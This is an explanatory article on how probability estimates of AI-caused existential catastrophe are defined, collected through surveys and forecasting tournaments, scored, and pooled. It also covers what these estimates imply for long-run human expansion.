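# Probability estimates of AI-caused existential catastrophe: whether they can be justified, and what they imply for long-run human expansion

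## What does a probability of AI catastrophe measure?

People who build or study artificial intelligence use "P(doom)" as shorthand for a person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of what its future could have been. Published estimates cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has given 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". People use such estimates to argue about regulation, the pace of AI development and whether humans will ever settle beyond Earth.

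The numbers reached a mass audience in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on AI training research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems act according to human goals and values), agreed in a reply, writing, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Their colleague Samuel Marks added that extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could come in the next few years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduced all three posts. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, that Coxon's post reached more than 100 million people overnight. Darren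 Jones, a former British Treasury minister, cited Hubinger's comments in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI, according to Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans*.

Only Hubinger stated a probability. Coxon and Marks wrote "could", which is compatible with almost any probability above zero. Hubinger's figure, more than 10%, is a lower bound, so it fits a private estimate of 11% or 60%. Press accounts made small but important changes to the claim. The headline of *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) dropped the "more than", and the article's opening paragraph added the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in Hubinger's post. A BBC report, reposted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), gave a greater than 10% chance that AI "could"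 kill all humans. Read literally, that is the probability that AI will be able to kill everyone, which should be higher than the probability that it will do so. The BBC also noted that Hubinger had not explained how the deaths would happen. Hubinger called the risk from present models low and worried about systems that improve themselves, which points to a loss of control. It is unclear whether the 10% also covers a person using AI to design a pathogen.

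### Which outcome

Much of the spread in published estimates comes from people answering different questions. Extinction means the death of all humans, though some surveys also count fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction. Disempowerment means a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future, with or without deaths. Existential catastrophe includes both. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) also includes a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove.

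Forecasters sometimes ask instead about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people. Today that threshold would mean over 800 million deaths and leave more than seven billion survivors, who might well recover. Grey and Segerie use "catastrophic" in a weaker sense, for risks that *affect* roughly a tenth of the world's population, and their examples include mass unemployment.

Some of these outcomes include others, which limits the probabilities a person can consistently assign to them. Every extinction is an existential catastrophe and also kills more than 10% of people, so extinction can't be more probable than either of those outcomes. Disempowerment can't be measured by the number of deaths, because it can happen with the whole population alive. If someone gives 4% to everyone dying and 8% to a permanent loss of control that people survive, their probability of existential catastrophe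 is 12%. A journalist could accurately quote either the 4% or the 12%, and readers would get very different impressions.

In September, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, wrote of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Chivers (2026) reported this under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. But Christiano had distinguished loss of control from extinction, writing that if humanity loses control "then most people could die", as quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The same article lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 25% for things going "really, really badly", an outcome with no definition.

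Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has given very different figures. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) quotes him as giving a 10% chance that AI will "wipe out humanity in the next 20 years" and, elsewhere, a risk of more than 50% "of the existential threat". The two figures need not conflict, because the larger one has a vaguer outcome and no date. Survey answers also vary with the question. In a 2022 poll, the typical answer rose from 5% to 10% when the question specifically mentioned losing control of AI (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

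### By when, and on what condition

A probability of catastrophe means little without a time period. Suppose the risk is exactly 10% in each decade, provided no catastrophe has already happened. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 0.9 for one decade and 0.9^n for n decades. Late 2026 to the end of 2100 is just under 7.5 decades, and 0.9^7.5 is about 0.45, so the risk by 2100 is roughly 55%. Over a thousand years, the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to about 1 in 38,000.

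Conversely, someone who says "10% by 2100" and assumes a constant risk is estimating only about 1.4% per decade. That is roughly a seventh of Hubinger's minimum, although both people would say "ten percent" in conversation.

But a constant rate is a doubtful assumption for AI. It suits a *state risk*, a danger that continues as long as some condition lasts, such as yearly exposure to nuclear war. Hubinger's worry about self-improving systems looks more like a *transition risk*, which people face once, when they cross a threshold. If the whole danger lies in building superhuman AI for the first time, and that happens within the decade, then no danger remains for people who survive the decade. The table starts from the same 10% and varies only what happens afterwards.

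| Risk after the first decade | Total by 2036 | Total by 2100 | Total after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% per decade | 10% | about 55% | over 99.99% |
| Halves every decade | 10% | about 19% | about 19% |
| Drops to zero | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Converting a ten-year probability into one for the century, let alone for the next few thousand years, requires a view about how the danger changes over time, and Hubinger's post doesn't include one. It would be a mistake to read the 55% as Hubinger's own belief.

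The conditions attached to an estimate can change it even more than its time frame does. Bensinger and colleagues, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, expect human extinction *if* researchers build superintelligence (AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities) with anything like current methods. A reader could agree and still think extinction unlikely, because they expect governments to halt the work or researchers to find better methods first.

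If AI poses a negligible risk of extinction before it becomes superhuman, the overall probability is a product:

P(extinction) = P(someone builds superhuman AI) × P(extinction, given that someone builds it)

Two people can give similar estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe while disagreeing about both how likely superhuman AI is and how dangerous it would be. One person might see a 10% chance that anyone builds superhuman AI within the decade and a 90% chance that it kills everyone if they do, which gives a 9% chance of catastrophe. Another might put those chances at 50% and 20%, which gives 10%. If both learned only that a company was certain to build superhuman AI next year, the first estimate would rise to 90% and the second to 20%.

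An unconditional estimate takes into account what its author expects people to do about the danger. Adding the phrase "without proper safeguards" makes the estimate conditional, so someone who expects good safeguards could give a high probability with the phrase and a low one without it.

### Credence, frequency and chance

The 10% is a *credence*, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. If an urn holds 100 balls and ten are red, a person with a 10% credence in an event is exactly as confident that it will happen as they are that a ball drawn blindly from the urn will be red. Hubinger's sentence therefore means that Hubinger is more confident that AI will kill all humans by 2036 than that the ball will be red.

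A *frequency* is the share of cases in some group in which an event occurred. The essay *AI might kill everyone* reports a credence in doom of a few percent, but a commenter on it reasoned from a frequency instead. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests an extinction risk of about 1 in 100,000 per decade. That is ten thousand times lower than Hubinger's minimum. The arithmetic is correct, but the result is an extinction rate for mammal species that had not built AI. Using any frequency to estimate risk in the coming decade requires judging that the past cases are similar enough, and that judgment is itself a matter of credence.

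Credence also differs from *physical chance*, a probability that is a feature of the world regardless of what anyone believes. An atom of carbon-14 has a 50% chance of decaying within about 5,700 years, and further study wouldn't change that. If a coin has already landed under someone's hand, its chance of being heads is either 0 or 100%, but 50% is still the sensible credence for anyone who hasn't looked. The future of AI may be more like the covered coin than the atom. If unknown facts already determine whether alignment will succeed, the physical chance of catastrophe is close to 0 or 100%, but a credence of 10% could still be reasonable.

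Some of the alarm in September came from people treating a credence as a frequency. Axios pointed out that inside an AI laboratory 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of disaster. An airline's accident rate is calculated from millions of flights. Hinton has described estimates like Hubinger's, presumably including his own, as a "gut feeling". In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the engineer Jake Gold (2026) objected that such figures come mostly from prior beliefs and judgment, not from data or a model. This is largely right as a description of a credence, but whether it disqualifies the number is a separate dispute.

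The number can still influence decisions and do harm. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers observes that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation. That calculation uses credences, which may be all people have when deciding what to do about an unprecedented event.

### Calibration and the Brier score

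Credences are personal, but some people's are better than others'. One test is *calibration*, which means that events a forecaster gives a probability of x% should happen about x% of the time. If a forecaster gives 200 different events a probability of 10%, about 20 of them should occur. Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts, so a single forecast can't be tested for it. Well-calibrated forecasts can also be uninformative. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning will be well calibrated but won't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

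The *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. In its common form it is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. For a forecast of an 80% chance of rain:

- It rains: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- It stays dry: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

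Forecasters average the score over many questions. The score is useful partly because it penalizes exaggeration. Someone who believes the probability is 10% can expect a score of 0.09 if they report 10%, but a worse score of 0.13 if they report 30%.

This scoring method is nearly useless for forecasts of extinction. If humanity is alive in 2036, a forecaster who gave extinction by then a 10% chance scores 0.01 and a skeptic who gave it 0.01% scores almost zero, so both look excellent. Survival would also do little to show which of them had been right. An observer who began evenly divided between the two would end up at only about 47 to 53 in the skeptic's favor, because both had expected survival. If humanity goes extinct, nobody is left to score the forecasts. Evidence about whose probabilities deserve trust therefore has to come from questions that resolve while people are still alive.

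### The bearing on long-run human expansion

Long-run human expansion means the lasting spread of humans, or of successors they have chosen, beyond Earth and eventually to other stars. If extinction would come before any settlement could support itself, a 10% probability of extinction caps the probability of expansion at 90%, and a 55% probability caps it at 45%. A constant 10% risk per decade would leave almost no chance of completing a project that needs a thousand years of preparation on Earth, whereas a one-time 10% risk would leave most of that chance. The cap depends on the type of catastrophe as well as its timing. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity might only delay expansion, and disempowerment could rule out a future that humans choose while leaving AI systems free to spread without them.

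## How are the estimates collected, and what do they say?

Hubinger volunteered a number on social media. Researchers who want comparable numbers from many people use *elicitation*, a procedure for getting probabilities from people that fixes the question, the form of the answer and the rule for choosing whom to ask. Four elicitations between 2022 and 2026 produced typical estimates from 0.38% to 10%. These estimates differ partly because the organizers asked different questions of different groups of people.

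### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, emailed a survey to every researcher it could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022. About 18,500 of the email addresses worked, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) first reported the results as a preprint, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the journal version in October 2025.

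Each respondent saw one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The general version, which had no deadline or condition, asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high numbers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the raw answers and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

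The other two versions added a cause or a deadline. Almost everyone also answered a fourth question, in which they had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
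|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same as the first, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming machines surpass people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% | 38% |

The first two rows are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more probable than all of them together, but its mean estimate was three points higher. The two groups were random samples of the same respondents, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The 2022 edition of the survey showed the same reversal. Perhaps respondents gave the higher estimate because naming a mechanism made the outcome easier to imagine.

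The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but this makes the effect look bigger than it was, because the share of people who answered 10% or more rose only from 47% to 51%. People like round numbers, and few answers fall between 5% and 10%, so the median jumps once that share reaches half.

The fourth row has the lowest mean of the four, though its numbers should be at least as high as the others. Its question assumes that the dangerous technology exists, and "extremely bad" covers more than extinction and disempowerment. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which may have left less for the worst one.

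News reports often shorten the 5% to a "chance of extinction". AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey says that nobody knows how much of the figure refers to literal extinction, and that researchers commonly seem more worried about other outcomes. Respondents also gave their answers three years ago, within a year of ChatGPT's release. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and in October 2025 said the results were "coming soon". Kauk, writing in November 2026, still used the 2023 answers as the human benchmark.

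### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The AI Impacts survey took people about 15 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran a much more demanding exercise from June to October 2022. In it, 169 people forecast dozens of questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, and debated them in teams. Some were experts on these dangers, and the rest were *superforecasters*, people with a record of very accurate predictions on short-run questions (those that resolve within about two years).

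*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives the group sizes as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. These two numbers are probably swapped, because Grace and colleagues count 88 superforecasters among those who answered the question on AI extinction.

Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and could earn money for accurate predictions and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Paying for accuracy is hard when the question concerns the year 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a partial solution, which was to reward participants for predicting each other's forecasts, because the organizers could check those predictions at once. The organizers were testing whether people who did this well would also be more reliable on long-range questions. The participants who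 did it best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source, but it is unknown whether their probabilities are more accurate.

The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The median was 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risks, and 4.75% among 15 people who study existential risk in general. The AI experts' median is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 10%. That interval reflects how much the median might have changed with a different sample of similar experts, not how unsure any of them felt. The median probability of extinction from all causes was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters.

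These figures are lower than the researchers' 5% partly because the question was narrower. It had a deadline and excluded outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control.

The organizers had hoped that discussion would bring the groups closer to agreement. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed its views much over four months of discussion. Participants who later commented on the institute's announcement partly blamed the format. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast, often waiting more than a week for feedback, and knowing a dozen mostly anonymous teammates only by their usernames.

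The gap may not have been mainly about AI. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, which seems to reflect a general difference in how dangerous people think the world is more than a disagreement over machine learning. The division has persisted. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller follow-up whose organizers deliberately chose people who disagreed. One side gave an estimate of 20% and the other 0.12%. Short-run results haven't settled which group to believe, because the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

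### The expert panel of 2026

The same institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has answered regular rounds of questions since June 2025. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's description of the project, the panel has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. It also has 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

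The ninth round, between May 19 and June 10, 2026, dealt with catastrophic risk. Panelists estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity within five years. They gave separate answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for the experts:

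| Progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The scenarios stop at 2030, so the 2% in the top row includes some risk from superhuman AI that arrives later. Someone who expects AI to overtake humans in 2045 can accept the slow scenario and still think AI very dangerous. The top and bottom rows therefore don't separate the risk without superhuman AI from the risk with it. The estimate for a world with no superhuman AI this century would presumably be lower than 2%.

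The question is about deaths, so it excludes a peaceful loss of control. Some panelists doubted that a catastrophe would kill so many people, because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such a smaller disaster by 2050, defined as an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

The institute also compared AI with other causes of catastrophe. In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share was roughly 30%. Panelists disagreed about which risks to attribute to AI. Some thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine a disaster without it. Others considered the familiar dangers substantial risks in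 their own right. If a terrorist used AI to help make a pathogen, for example, one forecaster could attribute the deaths to AI and another to bioterrorism, even if their expectations were identical.

### Asking the language models

Kauk, a researcher at Friedrich Schiller University Jena, put AI Impacts' general question, word for word, to 241 large language models from 33 developers on November 6, 2026. Each model had to state a probability and a 90% interval around it, choose the most likely cause from a list of four, and add a short explanation. The models had no web access. Kauk ran every query five times, at a total cost of about $35.

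The models' median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23 for the human researchers. Kauk averaged each model's five answers, which removes some random variation, but far too little to explain a fivefold difference. In 88% of answers, the models chose loss of control over AI as the cause.

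The models' agreement on 10% is much weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 people who had never read or spoken about the subject. The models learned from overlapping text, which probably included published expert polls and perhaps this question with its results. Developers also use similar methods to shape how models answer. About 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters, and Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments.

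A standard formula from statistics shows how much shared error can matter. If n estimates are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, then averaging them is only as informative as averaging this many independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors in 241 estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the estimates are worth about two independent ones. The 0.5 is only an illustration, because nobody can measure the correlation between errors on a question whose answer is unknown. A narrow spread doesn't show that the errors are independent, since models that all make the same mistake will also give similar estimates.

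Two of Kauk's results are harder to explain as models repeating the polls. First, more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at the cheap end of the market to 13.2% at the expensive end. Second, longer reasoning left the estimate almost unchanged but raised the top of the interval. Kauk says the data fit the possibility that more capable models have some insight into what they can do, but do not show that they have it. Newer models also agreed with one another more closely than older ones did, without giving higher estimates, but shared training data would explain this just as well.

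For now, the study is better evidence of the answers people get when they ask a chatbot about AI risk. They will usually get an answer near 10%, and may wrongly assume that human experts agree on that figure.

Only the language models and the AI researchers answered the same question, so the medians below cannot be used to rank all the groups from most optimistic to most pessimistic.

| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
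|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Death of more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |
| Language models, 2026 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | 10% |

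### Who answers

The survey's 15% response rate makes its results very uncertain. Among the researchers who answered the general question, 47% gave a probability of at least 10%. The share among all the researchers invited could be anywhere from about 7%, if no nonrespondent would have given such an estimate, to 92%, if all of them would have. The survey data alone can't exclude either extreme, so whether to trust the result depends on what else is known about the nonrespondents.

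AI Impacts has a fairly good case. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so most recipients had no obvious way of knowing that extinction would come up. Only about 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and 95% of those who answered one reached the end, so it is unlikely that many skeptics quit when they saw the word "extinction". The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and who therefore had little reason to take part out of worry.

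AI Impacts did measure one bias that would lower the overall median. Researchers who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia were less likely than average to respond, and their median was 10%. The evidence doesn't rule out a moderate bias, but it doesn't fit the idea that a few worried enthusiasts produced the 5% median.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed a self-selected audience at Harvard University, asking nearly the same question before the event began. The audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times that of the AI researchers. Self-selection is an obvious explanation, but the audience also answered more than two years after the researchers, chose from ranges instead of typing a number, and saw a version of the question with the word "unimpeded" added.

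This objection applies more strongly to the tournament's expert group than to the survey. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and in which concern about AI is common. The organizers had advertised for participants on the movement's online forum, in a post titled *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. Later, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

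One commenter argued that months of forecasting is a normal hobby for a superforecaster but a strange choice for a busy scientist, so the scientists who agree to it may be unusually open to strange ideas, including extinction by AI. This is plausible and, as the commenter suggested, could be tested with personality questionnaires. But attending a meetup doesn't make someone's estimate wrong. People who think AI is dangerous have a reason both to study it and to join a movement that takes it seriously, and the attendance figures can't show whether the movement or the arguments influenced their estimates.

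### Anchors and answer formats

*Anchoring* is the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they have seen. Published probabilities of doom can anchor the answers to later surveys. A researcher who has read that the typical expert gives 5%, or that an Anthropic employee gives more than 10%, may start from that figure and adjust it a little. If so, later surveys partly reflect the publicity given to earlier ones. The median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Stable opinions could explain this, but so could anchoring or a habit of writing "5%" for any small but serious risk.

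The tournament offers some evidence against a strong effect among people who already have a view. Its participants saw one another's estimates for months and had a financial incentive to take good arguments seriously, but they barely changed their own. People without a settled view seem to be far easier to influence.

A survey of college graduates that accompanied the tournament shows how much estimates can depend on the way the question is asked. Participants who were asked for a percentage gave a median estimate of 5% for the risk of human extinction. Others first saw examples of improbable events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then filled in a number in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million, which is lower by a factor of 750,000 and, taken literally, makes human extinction 50 times less likely than being killed by lightning.

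The experiment changed both the examples and the answer format, so it can't show which caused the difference. Commenters on the institute's announcement disagreed about this. One pointed out that people see percentages mostly in questions with answers between 5% and 95%, such as elections, and see odds mostly in connection with lotteries. Another suspected the examples and suggested a version that would separate the two explanations by showing common events, like a die landing on five, to people answering in odds and rare events to people answering in percentages.

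People disagree about whether the 5% from AI researchers has the same weakness. Skeptics argue that many respondents mean "possible but extremely unlikely" but, when asked for a percentage, enter a number thousands of times too large. AI Impacts replies that someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1. It also asks what the many answers of 10% and 50% would mean if 5% meant almost zero. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject, and had presumably seen other examples of rare events, gave somewhat higher numbers than the rest, with a median of 9%.

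These are good reasons to doubt that the researchers' median would fall to one in millions, but they don't show that it would stay at 5%. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's experts and superforecasters than among the public, though the test had covered only the public.

The format of a question affects AI researchers' answers despite their quantitative training. Some respondents to the 2023 survey named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of surpassing people at every task, and their answers implied a wait of 17 years. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date of the 50% chance moved from 2047 to 2116. These distortions are large, but they change the wait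 by a factor of two to four, far less than 750,000.

### A forecast of opinions, reported as a probability

Summarizing even a carefully collected answer can change what it claims. In one of its first rounds, in 2025, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute then announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and independently develops new cures for cancer.

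The 23% was the experts' prediction of a share of votes, not the probability of the scenario. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), a post on the effective altruism forum, quoted the question, which asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for reality. A critic compared treating this share as a probability to reading a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote as a 55% chance of winning the election.

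The expected vote share can be higher or lower than the expert's own probability. Suppose an expert is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 20% of the panel to call it slow, 60% moderate and 20% rapid. The institute's original summary would have reported a 20% chance of rapid progress for someone who considers it impossible. Another expert might think rapid progress 40% likely, and expect half the panel to choose it if it happens and nobody to choose it otherwise. The expected vote share is then 20%, half of that expert's probability. A vote for the rapid scenario as the *best* match also means only that it is closer to the truth than the other two, not that its novels and cancer cures have arrived.

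The institute asked in this way because "rapid progress" is too vague for a referee to judge, while a vote by the panel in 2030 will produce a definite result against which to score everyone's forecast. But this means the experts were forecasting opinions. After the criticism, the institute corrected the report and its announcement, which now give the 23% as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario.

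The distinction matters for anyone who wants a single overall figure from the panel's later estimates of catastrophe. The panel gave separate estimates for slow and rapid progress, so combining them requires weighting each by how likely that kind of progress is. Using the 23% as a weight would mean multiplying a risk of mass death by the predicted result of a vote rather than by the probability of that kind of progress.

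## How should differing estimates be combined?

The 1,321 answers to AI Impacts' survey have a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so the combined estimate varies with the method. The best method of *pooling*, or combining several people's probabilities into one, depends on what those people know and how much of that knowledge they share.

### Three rules and five estimates

Suppose five experts estimate the probability of the same AI catastrophe by the same date, and answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 70%.

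The *mean* is the sum of the estimates divided by their number, which gives 19.2%:

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The *median* is 5%, the middle value when the estimates are put in order. With an even number of estimates, the median is halfway between the middle two.

The *geometric mean of odds*, also known as *logarithmic pooling*, starts by turning each probability p into odds, o = p / (1 − p). A probability of 20% becomes odds of 0.25, or 1 to 4. The rule multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root and turns the result back into a probability:

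O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = O / (1 + O)

The experts' odds are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 2.33. Their product is about 0.00000031, and its fifth root gives pooled odds of about 0.05, or a probability of 4.8%. The method takes its name from an equivalent calculation, averaging the logarithms of the odds.

The median and the geometric mean of odds nearly coincide here, but they respond very differently when one expert's answer changes:

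| Change to the five estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2% | 5% | 4.8% |
| 0.1% becomes 0.0001% | 19.2% | 5% | 1.2% |
| 0.1% becomes 0% | 19.2% | 5% | 0% |
| 70% becomes 99.99% | 25.2% | 5% | 21% |

Replacing an estimate of one in a thousand with one in a million barely changes the arithmetic mean, because both numbers are close to zero. It lowers the geometric mean of odds much more, because the odds differ by a factor of about a thousand. The median does not change as long as every estimate stays on the same side of it.

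A single answer of 0% has odds of zero, so it makes the whole product zero whatever the other four experts believe. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this a "veto effect". Some of the AI researchers in the survey answered 0%, so the geometric mean of the group's raw odds is zero. An analyst could replace each zero with a small positive number, but the table shows how much the result would depend on that number.

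### Learning something new

A group that receives new evidence can pool its members' estimates and then update the result, or each member can update before the group pools. A pooling rule has *external Bayesianity* if both orders always give the same probability.

Suppose a promising method for controlling AI fails an important test, and all five experts agree that this failure is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. Each expert then multiplies their odds of catastrophe by four, following Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence. Their estimates rise to about 0.4%, 3.9%, 17%, 50% and 90%.

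| Rule | Update, then pool | Pool, then update |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 32% | 49% |
| Median | 17% | 17% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 17% | 17% |

Multiplying everyone's odds by four also multiplies their geometric mean by four, so logarithmic pooling always passes this test. The median passes here because a shared update leaves the experts in the same order, though it can fail with an even number of people, and the mean fails badly. Dietrich and List (2014) point out in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that when a method fails, anyone who controls when the group learns something can manipulate its final figure.

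Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling* (2024), doubt that external Bayesianity is always desirable. They imagine two equally expert racing fans who disagree about whether a horse won yesterday. When the newspaper reports that it did, the fan who thought it had won deserves more weight in any forecast of today's race, but a rule with fixed weights cannot make that adjustment.

The same reasoning can correct the mean. Suppose the test had an 80% chance of failing if a catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance otherwise. The most worried expert, who put catastrophe at 70%, would have given failure a 62% probability, while the least worried, at 0.1%, would have given it about 20%. If we make each expert's weight proportional to the probability they gave the failure, the most worried expert gets 39% of the weight and the least worried 13%. The weighted mean of the updated estimates is then 49%,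 the same result as pooling first and then updating. A survey that gives everyone equal weight year after year doesn't make this correction.

### When one expert may simply be right

The mean is the correct rule if one expert has the right model of the world, the others have nothing to add, and nobody can tell which expert that is. Each of the five then has a one-in-five chance of having the right model, so the probability of catastrophe is a fifth of 0.1%, plus a fifth of 1%, and so on, which comes to 19.2%. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean for this reason. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a comparison of pooling rules, also finds that an average is ideal when one of two readings of a situation is true, provided the weights match how likely each reading is.

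Disagreement about AI is partly like this. Someone who thinks superhuman AI would almost certainly escape control and someone who thinks control will be easy can't both be right, and a compromise between their theories may not describe any possible world. The mean also suits decisions that depend on expected losses. The expert at 70% contributes 14 of the 19.2 percentage points, and if that expert has a one-in-five chance of being right, the danger deserves attention no matter how small the other estimates are.

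But the result depends mostly on the one-in-five chance. A commenter on the essay described ten people estimating the chance that a lottery ticket will win. Nine say 1 in 100 million and one says 1 in 10, so the mean is about 1%, which would make the ticket well worth buying. Another commenter replied with a case in which the outlier is right. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine calculate a tiny probability from the length of the sequence, while the tenth looks up the sequence and finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. The ten estimates could be identical in both cases, so no formula that uses only the estimates can give the right answer in both.

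Another advantage of the mean is that the combined probabilities still add up to 100% when there are more than two outcomes. The essay's example has three experts and three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. The mean gives every outcome 33.3%. The geometric mean of odds gives each 32.5%, for a total of about 97%, and the median gives each 25%, for a total of 75%.

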